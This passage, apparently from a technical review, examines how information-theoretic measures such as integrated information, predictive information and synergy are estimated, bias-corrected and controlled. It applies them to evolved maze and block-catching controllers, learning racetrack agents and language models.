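Edlund and colleagues hoped that these measures could be used "even in the absence of fitness data". An analyst can compute Φ and predictive information without a fitness score because neither formula contains one. This does not support task-free measurement, however, because the states they put into the formulas came from agents that were navigating mazes. Joshi and colleagues also collected their data during navigation.

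These experiments therefore support using the measures on an animal whose fitness can't be determined, as long as researchers can record it behaving in its normal surroundings. They don't show that recordings of the animal cut off from those surroundings would be as informative. A researcher could test this by computing Φ for the evolved controllers from random input or from equally weighted states, and checking whether these values tracked fitness as closely as the values from the mazes did.

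### Matching complexity

A study can also use both kinds of data and measure the difference. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman had first applied neural complexity to a neural system isolated from its environment. Their 1996 paper, *A complexity measure for selective matching of signals by the brain*, defines matching complexity as the change in neural complexity when the system receives signals from that environment, compared with when it has no structured input.

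As a simplified example, consider single logic gates with two sensors. In the gates' own environment the sensors always agree, while the unstructured input consists of independent fair bits. An AND gate carries 1 bit about its sensors in its own environment and 0.81 bits under the unstructured input, a difference of +0.19. A gate that copies one sensor carries 1 bit in both cases, a difference of zero. An XOR gate carries nothing when the sensors agree and 1 bit when they are independent, a difference of −1. Under equal weights alone, XOR would score higher than AND, although it is useless in this environment.

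*Sleep-Dependent Synaptic Down-Selection (II)* illustrates a later version of matching with a single simulated neuron. Certain inputs tended to coincide in the neuron's environment, and its connections from those inputs were stronger than its other connections. When those inputs coincided, it was more likely to fire than a neuron with uniform connections. Its additional firing matched the frequency of the coincidences almost perfectly.

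The brain-imaging study *Stimulus Set Meaningfulness and Neurophysiological Differentiation* made a similar comparison in people. Their neural complexity was highest while they watched a film, lower for a scrambled version and lowest for television noise. The differences held in five repetitions of the analysis, each with a new selection of ways to divide the brain regions in two. The amount of information on the screen can't explain this order, because noise is harder to predict, pixel by pixel, than a film.

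Correlations within the images are harder to exclude. Neighbouring parts of a film resemble each other, and some of these correlations could pass directly into the brain's activity. The same thing happens in the network of two sensors and an AND unit. Its multi-information rises from 0.81 bits with independent inputs to 2 bits when the sensors agree, an increase of 1.19 bits. However, 1 bit of that increase comes from the sensors' agreement with each other, which would be there without the AND unit. Subtracting it leaves the same 0.19 bits as before. For a brain or a large network, the analyst has to measure the correlations in the input separately before making this correction.

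### What task-free can mean for a language model

A language model computes only when it receives text, so it has no resting activity to record. The nearest equivalent is to give it only the marker that begins a text and let it continue, feeding each word it produces back in as input. But developers first train such models to predict text, so a model that writes freely is still doing something close to its original task. If it always picks the most probable next word, it will also produce the same text every time, leaving no variation between runs to measure.

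Random input is easy to produce but far from normal use. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads), there are about 10^94 possible prompts of 20 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Giving every possible prompt equal weight is the closest analogue to Balduzzi and Tononi's procedure. The analyst could instead set the values of the hidden units directly, but those values are continuous, so Barrett and Seth's objection applies and the analyst has to choose a distribution.

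Ordinary text without a question or instruction is task-free in another sense, because the model still predicts text but isn't asked to do the arithmetic or translation that a researcher might be interested in. Researchers studying a language model therefore need to specify which task their data leave out. Results from a set of prompts, such as the synergy between attention heads that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reported, describe the model running on those prompts rather than the model alone.

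A researcher can adapt the comparison used in matching by recording the same units on ordinary text and on the same text with its words shuffled, which is roughly the counterpart of the scrambled film. Shuffling keeps the word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning, so a value that stays the same probably does not depend on how the model processes grammar or meaning.

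## Estimating the values and checking them against chance

A recording of a trained network is a table of numbers, with one row per time step and one column per unit. Computing a value in bits from that table requires several decisions besides the choice of measure, and each can change the value as much as that choice does.

### From activity to samples

In the maze agent, each unit is one bit. In a language model, a unit could be a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer, and a head's output for each token is a vector with many entries. According to Riedl and Rosas, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reduced each head's output to one number per token, the length of that vector. This makes it practical to compare every pair of heads but discards the vector's direction. If a head produced one vector for "yes" and the opposite vector for "no", both would have the same length, so the number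 would carry no information about the answer.

The value also depends on the time step. Successive readings of the sticky coin share 0.53 bits, but if an analyst records only every fifth reading, the value falls to 0.08 bits. A language model has a natural step of one token, but a controller simulated in continuous time has none, and very short steps make almost any unit look highly predictable. Riedl and Rosas ask researchers to report at least one alternative for both the unit and the time step.

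### Four kinds of estimator

The simplest estimator divides each variable's range into bins, counts how often each combination of bins occurs, and puts the frequencies into the formula for mutual information. It can detect any kind of dependence that remains after binning, but it needs several samples for each possible combination.

If two variables have a joint bell-curve distribution, their correlation ρ is enough:

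I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²).

A correlation of 0.5 gives −½ log₂(0.75), or about 0.21 bits, and a correlation of 0.9 gives about 1.2 bits. For two vectors, the analyst finds the pairs of weighted sums, one from each vector, that correlate most strongly, applies the formula to each pair and adds the results. This requires far less data than counting but captures only linear dependence. If X is symmetric around zero and Y = X², then X completely determines Y, but their correlation is zero and so is the estimate. The formula also gives 0 bits for XOR.

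One partial fix is to replace each value with its rank and map the ranks onto a bell curve before applying the formula. This helps with Y = X³, because cubing preserves the order of the values, but not with Y = X².

Nearest-neighbour estimators don't assume that the distribution has a particular shape. For each sample, they find the distance to a near neighbour (for example, the third closest), measured using both variables together. They then count the samples within that distance on each variable alone. The fewer there are, the stronger the dependence. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) explains why such methods often fail beyond about ten dimensions in total. If the finest detail in the distribution is a tenth as wide as its range, estimation requires many more than 100 samples in two dimensions and many more than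 10 billion in ten.

Neural estimators train a second network, the critic, to distinguish real pairs of values from mismatched ones. The better the critic does, the higher the estimate. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested several of these estimators on data where the true information was known. The widely used InfoNCE can't exceed the logarithm of the number of pairs it compares at once, so it levelled off at 7 bits with batches of 128. SMILE, which limits the critic's scores to keep the estimate stable, gave estimates that were too high when the true information was high. All the estimators gave estimates that were too low when the data had first passed through random nonlinear networks.

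Those tests supplied fresh data at every training step. With a fixed recording, the critic can also memorise the pairs it has seen. Abdelaleem and colleagues therefore stop training early and repeat the estimate on subsets of the data to see whether it changes. With these checks, they got reliable values for 500-dimensional variables from as few as 256 samples, but only where a few hidden factors accounted for the dependence.

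| Estimator | Assumption | Data needed | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting in bins | the bins preserve what matters | several samples per joint state | values too high, and dependent on bin width |
| Gaussian formula | joint bell curve | many more samples than dimensions | misses nonlinear dependence |
| Nearest neighbours | smooth distribution | moderate in low dimensions | breaks down beyond about ten dimensions |
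| Trained critic | few hidden factors, flexible critic | hundreds of samples at best, often far more | ceilings, instability and memorisation |

Counting works well for binary controllers because their states need no binning. For the continuous units of a trained network, the Gaussian formula seems a sensible baseline to start with. Abdelaleem and colleagues point out that a neural estimator that does worse than a linear method on Gaussian data is missing structure in the data.

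### How counting finds information in noise

Suppose two unrelated variables each have eight equally likely bins, and an analyst has 200 samples. There are 64 combinations with about three samples each. By chance, some combinations occur more often than others, and the formula treats this unevenness as dependence. For independent variables with R and S bins and N samples, the average error is approximately

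bias ≈ (R − 1)(S − 1) / (2N ln 2).

Here that is 49/277, or about 0.18 bits, although the true value is zero.

More data reduces the error, but adding variables quickly cancels the benefit. A pair of such variables has 64 joint states. For two such pairs and 10,000 samples, the formula gives an error of 3,969/13,863, or about 0.29 bits, which is larger than before despite fifty times as much data. The formula slightly underestimates the error in both cases because it assumes many samples per combination. The expected errors are closer to 0.20 and 0.32 bits.

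In the extreme case where all 200 samples fall into different states on both variables, each state of one variable occurs with exactly one state of the other. The estimate is then log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, whether or not the variables are related. *Limitations to estimating mutual information in large neural populations* (2020) makes this argument for any histogram estimate with enough states.

### Why the error looks like synergy

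The joint terms have much larger errors than the single ones, which is a serious problem for any measure that subtracts the parts from the whole. Suppose the two pairs are the present and next states of two units that produce pure noise. The whole appears to carry 0.29 bits forward, while each unit alone appears to carry 49/13,863, or 0.004 bits. Whole-minus-sum information is therefore about 0.28 bits, even though neither unit affects anything.

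Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, found the same imbalance in PID. For a target with S bins, two sources with R bins each, and N samples, the error in synergy grows as S × R²/N, and the error in redundancy grows at most as S × R/N. Doubling the number of bins per source therefore roughly quadruples the false synergy but at most doubles the false redundancy. In some of their simulations, small samples made synergy appear larger than redundancy when redundancy was actually larger.

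No unbiased estimator of entropy exists, so every correction is approximate. Panzeri and Treves (1996) proposed calculating the bias and subtracting it. Lorenz and colleagues tested two other methods on PID. One repeats the estimate on half and a quarter of the data and extrapolates to an unlimited sample. The other shuffles the target relative to the sources, which removes any real relationship, and subtracts whatever information remains. For synergy, extrapolation tends to leave the estimate slightly too high and shuffling slightly too low, so Lorenz and colleagues recommend a weighted combination of the two.

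The corrections worked well when the number of samples, N, exceeded 4SR². With eight bins per variable, this requires more than 2,048 samples for a single target and two sources. Extrapolation fails for Gaussian PID, so Lorenz and colleagues resampled from the fitted distribution instead. The corresponding threshold was 12 samples per dimension of a source or target.

The Gaussian case also shows that a correction can introduce its own error. *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) raised the problem of bias in PID and proposed a correction that assumes bias inflates the synergistic and non-synergistic parts of the information proportionally. Lorenz and colleagues found that it does not, and that the correction could leave errors of 30% to 40% of the true joint information.

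The effect can be large in brain recordings. In *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form*, Sheelo, Golan and Pakman (2026) used scans of eight people looking at photographs to measure the information that the left and right primary visual areas carry about a later visual area. When the later area was in the left hemisphere, the average joint information was 242 bits before correction and 115 bits after it. Synergy fell from 73 bits to 24. When they shuffled the target to remove any relationship, the uncorrected estimate was still 127 bits, and synergy was the largest part.

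After correction, the shuffled data gave values within about 1 bit of zero, which is reassuring. But the data fall short of the threshold that Lorenz and colleagues propose. The combined recordings had at least 2,813 dimensions, which would require more than 11,000 images, and no participant had more than 9,841. A study of language models could easily have the same problem, since layers often have thousands of units, although running more text through a model is much easier than scanning a person for longer.

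### Infinite information in deterministic networks

Most trained networks are deterministic when in use, so the same input always produces the same hidden activity. If X is a continuous input and T is a hidden unit that varies smoothly with it, the exact value of T can determine X to any number of decimal places, so I(X;T) is infinite. The Gaussian formula likewise grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

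Binning makes the mutual information between X and T finite, but its value then depends on the bin width the analyst chooses. Since X determines T, the mutual information between X and the binned T is the entropy of the binned T. If T is spread evenly between 0 and 1, eight bins give 3 bits and 64 bins give 6, and each halving of the bin width adds one bit. With a finite set of inputs, the value stops rising once every input has its own bin. It then equals the logarithm of the number of inputs, so it depends only on the size of the data set.

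Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, reply that the infinity arises only with infinitely many bins. They injected random values into one layer and measured how much information reached the next. For a single connection, the curve of information against connection strength had the same shape with 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins, and only its height changed. This supports comparing values measured at the same bin width, but it does not support treating a value as a property of the network. The calculation required 10 million samples for layers of at most 25 units.

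Another option is to add noise of a known size to the activity before measuring the information. This makes the information finite, but its value depends on the amount of noise, which the analyst must also choose unless the network has noise of its own.

### The information bottleneck dispute

This problem was central to a dispute about why deep networks generalise, or perform well on examples they were not trained on. In 2015 Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that each layer T learns to keep information about the correct label Y while discarding other information about the input X. They called this an information bottleneck. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that training has two phases. According to *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026), I(X;T) and I(T;Y) both rise in the first phase, and in the second I(X;T) falls while I(T;Y) stays about the same. This compression was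 supposed to improve generalisation.

Andrew Saxe and colleagues challenged this in 2018. They found compression in networks with tanh units, whose output lies between −1 and 1, but not in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the ReLU networks generalised well anyway.

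Binning can account for the difference. Suppose a tanh unit's values are spread evenly over eight bins early in training, giving an entropy of 3 bits. As its weights grow, its values move towards the two extremes. Once half are in the lowest bin and half in the highest, the entropy is 1 bit. The binned entropy has fallen by 2 bits, even though the exact values still determine the unit's input. A ReLU unit has no upper limit, so growing weights spread its positive values out instead of pushing them together.

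According to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues then showed that in deterministic networks the binned estimates can track clustering, the tendency of a layer to give similar activity to different inputs. Clustering may well matter for classification, but it is a change in the distances between activity patterns and doesn't have to involve any loss of information.

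Some later results count against the critics. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Marylou Gabrié and colleagues that found compression with ReLU units when part of the input was irrelevant to the task, and a more recent study that found both phases in a large image classifier. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* replaces the quantity that becomes infinite and reports clear compression phases where the original version fails. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) extends the idea to language models by treating their training as lossy compression, and it acknowledges the earlier objections.

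The general claim that deep networks compress their inputs during training and generalise because of it has not held up. Some networks do compress by some measures, but researchers still disagree about which measures are meaningful. A report that a layer "lost information" during training is therefore hard to interpret without the estimator, the bin width or noise level, and the type of unit.

### Controls

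Bias correction deals with one source of error. Other explanations for a high value need controls of their own.

| Control | What it helps rule out | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time-shifted surrogates | chance, estimation bias and each unit's own persistence | shared input |
| Untrained networks | effects of the architecture alone | which aspect of training matters |
| Size-matched networks | values that rise with the number of units | differences in activity levels |
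| Repeated training runs | an unusual starting point | dependence on one task or design |
| A second redundancy function | an artefact of one rule | errors that both rules share |

To make a time-shifted surrogate, the analyst shifts one unit's record by a long interval relative to the other's and recalculates the measure, repeating this for many different intervals. Each unit keeps its own pattern over time but loses its alignment with the other. Shuffling the time steps would also destroy each unit's persistence, so even unrelated units could exceed the control. Two independent sticky coins, which tend to repeat their last result, appear to share about four and a half times as much information, on average, as the same readings in shuffled order, because long runs in one often happen to overlap with long runs in the other.

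Time shifts also reveal the false synergy that the minimum rule finds between two units that each store their own bit. Shifting one unit's record relative to the other's leaves each unit's memory intact, so the surrogate shows the same synergy as the original, and subtracting it removes the artefact. For attention heads, the equivalent surrogate could pair one head's activity on one text with another head's activity on a different text. Surrogates can't separate interaction from shared input, so two sensors facing the same wall will score well above their surrogates even if neither affects the other.

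Riedl and Rosas report that the synergistic core in language models is absent from randomly initialised networks, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. But an untrained network may differ from a trained one in many other ways, including how much its units vary, so a random network that matches the trained one more closely is a stricter test. The networks should be matched on number of samples as well as size, since the estimation bias depends on both.

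Repeated runs matter because even thousands of time steps from one network provide evidence about only that network. Marrow and colleagues trained three networks per condition from different starting weights, which is enough to reveal a very unstable result but not to estimate the spread with any precision. Riedl and Rosas specify that the second redundancy function should come from a different family than the first and be able to disagree with it. They also recommend testing the procedure on simple cases with known answers, such as XOR and AND.

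### Reading a published value

A reader can check most published values with a few questions:

- What are the units and the time step, and how did the researchers turn activity into numbers?
- Which estimator did they use, and does the conclusion hold with different bins or noise levels?
- How many samples did they have for each joint state or dimension?
- How large was the value before bias correction, and how large was it in the surrogates?
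- How many separately trained networks did they measure, and what did untrained ones of the same size score?
- If the claim is about synergy or redundancy, does it hold under a second rule that could have contradicted it?

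## What the measures track in evolved and learning controllers

### Sixty-four runs in the maze

Edlund and colleagues evolved controllers for the door-signal maze in 64 runs. Each run began with 300 random genomes and lasted 50,000 generations. A genome encoded a set of logic gates, their connections and the probability of each output. Genomes that took the agent further through the maze left more offspring, and the maze changed every 100 generations so that no lineage could adapt to one layout. After each run, they traced the surviving population back to a single ancestor at generation 49,000. They scored that ancestor's controller and computed the six measures in the ten control mazes.

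In the run that produced the best controller, the agent at generation 2,000 walked through an opening if it stood in front of one, otherwise wandered at random, and scored 16% of the maximum. By generation 14,000 it followed a wall in one direction and turned back when it hit the side of the maze, which raised its score to 48%. Memory of the door signal appeared around generation 15,000, and the controller eventually reached 88%. A hand-written controller scored only 93%, because the gates are always slightly random. All six measures rose at first, changed markedly when the memory appeared, and levelled off when fitness did.

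To compare the measures, Edlund and colleagues ranked the 64 final controllers by fitness and by each measure. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Measure | What it counts | Rank correlation with fitness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Φ_MC | integration within the main complex | 0.937 |
| Φ_atom | integration across single units | 0.784 |
| Multi-information | dependence at one moment | 0.776 |
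| I_pred | present sensors and next motors | 0.63 |
| SI_atom | the whole's information minus that of single units | 0.553 |
| I_total | everything that carries over one step | 0.335 |

Edlund and colleagues attribute this order to memory. Once a controller stores the door signal, it has to combine that bit with its current sensor readings, and they think measures of integration reflect this best. A sensor-to-motor measure should do worse the more an agent relies on memory.

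### How much the correlations support

The 64 controllers fall into two groups, those above 70% of maximum fitness and those below about 60%. Exceeding 70% requires using the door signal, which takes at least one bit of memory. A measure that separated the two groups but ordered controllers at random within them would have an expected rank correlation with fitness of 0.75 if the groups were equal in size, and 0.56 if one group made up a quarter of the runs. The correlations for Φ_atom and multi-information are therefore not far from what a measure could achieve by detecting only whether a controller has memory. Φ_MC has a higher correlation, so it probably also orders controllers by fitness within the groups.

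Φ_MC's lead over predictive information is large, and Edlund and colleagues report it as highly significant. The same kind of test gives a p-value of about 0.08 for Φ_atom's lead, which is weak evidence. This test treats the two correlations as coming from separate samples, and a test designed for shared samples might be more sensitive. So the data support a claim about Φ_MC more clearly than a claim about integration measures in general.

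The multi-information results also fit poorly with the memory explanation. Multi-information covers only a single moment, yet it correlated with fitness about as well as Φ_atom did. Adding SI_atom, the part of Φ_atom that spans two time steps, raised the correlation by only 0.008.

Φ_MC was almost always below 2 bits in these twelve-bit controllers, and the main complex usually consisted of sensors and motors and only occasionally included the memory bit. The gates can't write to the sensors, so the motors can affect the next sensor reading only through the maze. The Φ_MC of a complex made of sensors and motors therefore measures, at least in part, how tightly the agent and the maze are coupled. This coupling could easily rise with skill, because a good navigator responds consistently to walls and moves in ways that make its next readings follow from its present ones.

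This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that Φ_MC is high because a single complex integrates the stored door signal with other information. A complex without bit 9 can still hold some memory, though, because the best controller reads back its left motor bit to remember which way it is going.

Edlund and colleagues also leave one result unexplained. They expected predictive information not to follow fitness in controllers that use memory. It didn't in a run that reached 74% of maximum fitness with a memory loop between bit 9 and the motors, but it did in the run with the best controller, which also used memory. This may be less puzzling if both measures mainly reflect the coupling between sensors and motors, though nobody has tested that explanation on these controllers.

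None of this shows that integration causes fitness. A better agent visits more varied states, which can raise an information measure without any relevant change in the agent's wiring. Joshi and colleagues repeated the maze experiment and drew a more cautious conclusion, that the minimum integration among controllers of a given fitness rises with fitness. This suggests that some integration is necessary for high fitness, though a controller could have plenty of it and still navigate badly.

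### Tasks that demand more memory

Researchers can go beyond correlation by changing what the task requires and checking whether integration changes with it. Albantakis and colleagues did this with their block-catching agents, which have two sensors, four hidden units and two motors. For each of four tasks, they ran evolution 50 times, with 60,000 generations per run, and scored every agent on 128 falling blocks.

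The tasks differ mainly in how much an agent has to remember. In Task 1 the blocks to avoid are wide enough to switch on both sensors at once, so the agent can recognise them from a single reading and needs memory only to work out which way a block is moving. In Task 2 neither block can switch on both sensors, so the agent also needs memory to work out a block's size. Task 3 has four block sizes, but classifying them still requires only one step of memory. In Task 4 every block is wide enough to switch on both sensors, and the agent has to combine information from at least three steps.

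| Task | Widths to catch | Widths to avoid | Mean final fitness | Concepts and fitness | Φ and fitness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94.2% | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94.0% | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 82.9% | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 79.5% | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The last two columns give average rank correlations. Concepts and Φ are defined as in IIT 3.0, where either a single hidden unit or a group of units can specify a concept. The number of concepts and Φ both increased during evolution in every task, and both correlated most strongly with fitness in Task 4.

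These correlations are much lower than 0.937, but the two experiments are not directly comparable. Edlund and colleagues compared the final controllers of separate runs, whereas Albantakis and colleagues followed each lineage through time and averaged the results. Albantakis and colleagues also used a different version of Φ, which excludes sensors and motors from any complex and so removes the coupling through the environment that complicates the maze result. With this version, Φ followed fitness only weakly in the easier tasks.

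The perfect controllers in Task 1 help explain why. Thirteen lineages reached 100% fitness, and seven of them did so with a Φ of zero, using two hidden units that each fed back into itself but not into the other. In one lineage, Φ appeared early and then dropped back to zero just as fitness jumped. In another, Φ became positive at generation 51,712, and by the next measurement, 512 generations later, fitness had risen from 87.5% to 100%. Someone who saw only the second lineage would probably conclude that integration had solved the task, even though seven lineages solved it with zero Φ.

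High-performing controllers were more often integrated when the task demanded more memory. In Task 2, 16 of the 22 perfect controllers had a positive Φ. In Task 4, no lineage reached 100%, but all eight that exceeded 90% were integrated, and the best controller without integration reached 89.8%. The fittest Task 4 controller got 125 of 128 blocks right and had an average Φ of 1.13.

Fitness differs between the tasks, so Albantakis and colleagues also compared lineages at similar fitness. They found a higher Φ in the seven best Task 4 lineages, whose average fitness matched that of Task 1, than in any of the other three tasks. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that Φ just rises with fitness, although seven lineages is a small sample.

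They also made Task 1 harder by changing the agent instead of the blocks. With one sensor disabled, an agent can no longer recognise a wide block from a single reading. The number of concepts and Φ both rose to about their Task 4 levels, and the integration measures followed fitness in 36 of 50 lineages, compared with 12 when both sensors worked. Disabling one motor also raised Φ, because the agent had to coordinate its movements over several steps. Flipping each sensor reading with a probability of 1% had no effect on average. The 20 lineages that coped best with the noise had clearly more concepts, but the differences in integration were too small to be conclusive.

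*When is an action caused from within?* (2019) reports a similar pattern in agents evolved on a baseline task, a harder task or a version with one sensor. Measures of structure and dynamics generally rose with fitness, and connections between hidden units were denser when the task was harder. But the number of direct connections from sensors to motors fell during evolution in the baseline and one-sensor conditions.

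The sensor-to-motor measure behaved differently from Φ in the block tasks too. In Tasks 1 and 2, the information shared by sensors and motors peaked early and then declined as the agents' memory capacity grew. The information the whole network carried from one state to the next rose in every task and was highest in Task 4. These results fit Edlund and colleagues' explanation for the maze better than the maze data do.

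The four tasks show that a demand for memory tends to produce integration when hidden units are scarce. Scarcity matters because, as Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge, a network with enough units and time steps could solve any task with a Φ of zero. With only four hidden units, reusing the same units in several combinations is one of the few ways to fit in more functions. A network with thousands of units is under much less pressure to reuse them.

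Greater variety may be another advantage of integrated solutions. Across all generations of Task 1, the perfect controllers with a positive Φ had 341 different transition tables and produced 332 different patterns of behaviour. Those with a Φ of zero had 60 tables and 44 patterns. A more varied population might adapt faster if the task changed, but this remains a prediction because the tasks stayed the same in these runs.

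### Does evolution keep raising complexity?

The block-catching agents started with no connections, so their Φ was zero and could only go up. Because random mutations add connections, Φ would probably rise somewhat even if integration were useless. Edlund and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing lineages with each other, since all 64 had the same number of generations to drift. A plot of rising complexity over time needs a different control.

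Polyworld is a simulated ecology in which agents with simple vision survive, reproduce and die, with no fitness score beyond survival and reproduction. Williams (2019), in *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Behavior*, compared its evolving networks with a null model of neutral evolution, in which adaptive behaviour gives a lineage no advantage. As the agents developed a successful survival strategy, their networks moved towards small-world wiring, dynamics near the boundary between order and chaos, and more effective information processing. These trends differed significantly from those under neutral evolution, so drift alone does not account for them.

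When Williams made the environment more difficult, each of the properties increased further. This fits the result from the block tasks better than it fits a general law that evolution raises complexity. In the maze, the measures stopped rising when fitness did, and in Task 1 a lineage improved while losing its integration. Together, these experiments suggest that selection raises neural complexity while new abilities still increase fitness, but they give little reason to expect the rise to continue after that.

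### Selecting for the measures directly

If integration helps an agent adapt, rewarding integration during evolution ought to speed adaptation up. Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, tried this with eight measures, one at a time. They used the following fitness formula:

fitness = 1.1^a × (κ/κ_max + 1),

where a is the agent's performance and κ/κ_max is the measure as a fraction of its largest possible value. The bonus can at most double fitness, which is worth about seven additional correct blocks out of 80. An agent can't get far on the bonus alone, but a mutation that raises the measure without yet affecting performance now has a better chance of surviving.

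In the block-catching task, only about a tenth of populations find an optimal solution. The others usually get stuck at around 80% of maximal fitness, where every small change makes the agent worse. A reward for something other than performance should help because it gives evolution another way to move past that point. Schossau and colleagues ran 128 populations for 10,000 generations under each condition. Their agents had a four-bit retina, so their task differs in its details from the one Albantakis and colleagues used.

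Rewarding Φ_atom helped, and so did rewarding R, the information that hidden states carry about the environment beyond what the sensors supply. Rewarding two structural properties, a longer genome and sparser connections, helped most. Rewarding the longest path between any two units in the network also helped. Rewarding either sensor-to-sensor or sensor-to-motor predictive information made a population less likely to produce a perfect agent.

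Schossau and colleagues repeated the experiment with a task that has no body or environment, in which a deterministic network has to output a sequence that looks random. Φ_atom, genome length and path length helped again. Predictive information hurt again, and this time so did sparse wiring. They report that dense wiring did worse than no bonus in the block task, but their conclusions list it among the measures that generally helped in both tasks.

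This is the most direct causal evidence from evolved controllers, because the researchers selected for Φ_atom instead of only measuring it. It supports the claim that selecting for Φ_atom makes good controllers easier to find, but it does not show that integration made them good. Rewarding genome length helped more, even though a longer genome does not by itself process information. Both rewards may work by keeping useful raw material in the population until a later mutation puts it to use.

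Selecting for the measures without rewarding performance helps a little to distinguish the two possibilities. In the random-sequence task, selecting for any of them did not improve performance substantially, though Φ_atom had a very small measurable effect. High integration alone therefore seems to be of little use in that task.

Rewarding predictive information did harm in Schossau and colleagues' experiments, although Martius and colleagues had used it successfully to get robots to organise their own movements without a task to solve. Rewarding a close link between current sensor readings and next actions favours agents that react, but both of Schossau and colleagues' tasks require memory. Schossau and colleagues suggest that a version with a longer delay, or one that accounts for the previous action, might do better.

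### Learning, and what the body takes over

All the controllers so far were fixed during an agent's lifetime. In *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity*, Langer and Ay (2022) measured agents while they learned and found that the relation between integration and success can run in the opposite direction.

The agents drive around a simulated racetrack and have to avoid touching the walls. Each has two wall sensors, a bit that registers contact with a wall, two hidden units and two motor units. An agent that touches a wall is stuck until it turns away. Some agents also have a prediction node, which uses the hidden units and the motors to predict the next sensor state. These agents plan with the predictions, so a wrong prediction leads to bad decisions, and they have to improve their predictions and behaviour together. For comparison, other agents plan directly with the statistics of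 their own experience instead of learning a separate model.

Langer and Ay measure integration as the information that each hidden unit takes from the other, given its own previous state and the current sensor reading:

I(M¹_{t+1}; M²_t | M¹_t, S_{t+1}) + I(M²_{t+1}; M¹_t | M²_t, S_{t+1}).

Another measure, I(S_{t+1}; S_t | R_t), is how much the present sensor state helps predict the next one once the motor state is known. It is called morphological computation because it reflects work that the body and the environment do for the controller. The usual example is a soft robotic hand, which can hold a fragile object without precise calculations because its fingers yield under pressure.

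In the most successful third of agents with a prediction node, the integration value rose for about the first 400 steps, then fell sharply, and was between 0.05 and 0.15 after 20,000 steps. In unsuccessful agents it stayed between about 0.3 and 0.38. Morphological computation was higher in the successful agents, averaging 1.64 compared with 1.5 in the others. Langer and Ay interpret this to mean that an agent needs a complex controller until it has learned how its movements affect what it senses, after which it can rely more on the interaction between its body and the track.

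The comparison agents support this. Those with direct access to their own statistics performed much better overall, and their controllers soon had almost no influence on their movements. Langer and Ay also made some of these agents stop updating their statistics early, after as few as 50 steps. The less accurate the resulting model, the more the controller mattered and the less the agent exploited its body and surroundings.

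Someone who measured only the trained agents would find that the successful ones had less integration, and might conclude that integration is bad for performance. To test whether it matters during learning, Langer and Ay removed the connections between the two hidden units:

| Agents | Average success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Random movement | 7.95% |
| Prediction node, hidden units connected | 15.21% |
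| Prediction node, hidden units separated | 8.01% |
| Direct statistics, hidden units connected | 33.83% |
| Direct statistics, hidden units separated | 33.69% |

The success rate is the share of time an agent was not stuck. Separating the hidden units nearly eliminated the benefit of learning for agents that had to learn a model, but made almost no difference to agents that already had good predictions and didn't need to learn one. It is therefore unlikely that the separation just damaged the controller overall.

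About 2% of the separated agents met the standard for success, compared with a third of the connected ones. Their prediction nodes combined information from the hidden units and motors much more than those of connected agents did. This integration seems to have moved to another part of the agent, so a low value between the hidden units would have misrepresented the controller as a whole.

The effect is clear, but these agents were not good drivers. An agent with a prediction node had to avoid being stuck only 16.8% of the time to count as successful. Langer and Ay also suggest that the task may be too simple to need a controller once an agent has learned it, which could reconcile their results with those from the maze. Like Task 1 of the block-catching experiments, the racetrack can be handled by reacting, in this case to walls. In the maze, the door signal disappears every time, so the agent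 needs memory throughout its life. Integration would then fall after learning unless the agent needs information that its environment no longer provides.

### Better prediction without better performance

In *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024) separate learning to predict from learning to perform, in a later experiment on the same kind of racetrack. Their agents choose actions using an internal probabilistic model and try to minimise free energy. In this experiment, free energy is the agent's average surprise at its observations, which is higher when the agent had assigned a lower probability to what it then observed.

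They trained 1,000 agents with two binary internal units, 1,000 with three and 1,000 with four. Agents with lower free energy tended to have higher integration and higher multi-information within the model, and this relation became stronger as the model grew. With four units it was strong for both measures. It was weaker for the Φ of IIT 3.0 and weaker still for the measures from IIT 4.0.

Free energy, however, was almost uncorrelated with success at avoiding the walls. The rank correlations were 0.02, −0.06 and −0.07 for the three sizes. Excluding the agents that almost never got free strengthened them only to between −0.1 and −0.33. A few agents had very low free energy and a success rate near zero. An agent stuck at a wall can only turn on the spot, which probably makes its observations easy to predict.

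So a measure can rise as an agent's model improves and still fail the test that Edlund and colleagues proposed, which requires a good measure to rise with adaptation. Such a measure would be a poor guide to performance, but it might be a reasonable guide to how much structure an agent's model contains.

### Hidden states in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, now allows similar tests on larger networks. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) uses information decomposition to measure causal emergence in the internal representations of such agents during training. Causal emergence is information about the future that the whole carries beyond what its parts carry. It predicted the agent's final reward in all of the tasks, and in most of them the representations changed in directions that aligned with increasing reward.

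Predicting the outcome of training would be useful, especially early on. The natural benchmark is a forecast based on the reward so far, because agents that learn quickly at the start often finish well too. A measure that only matched this benchmark would take extra work to compute without improving the prediction.

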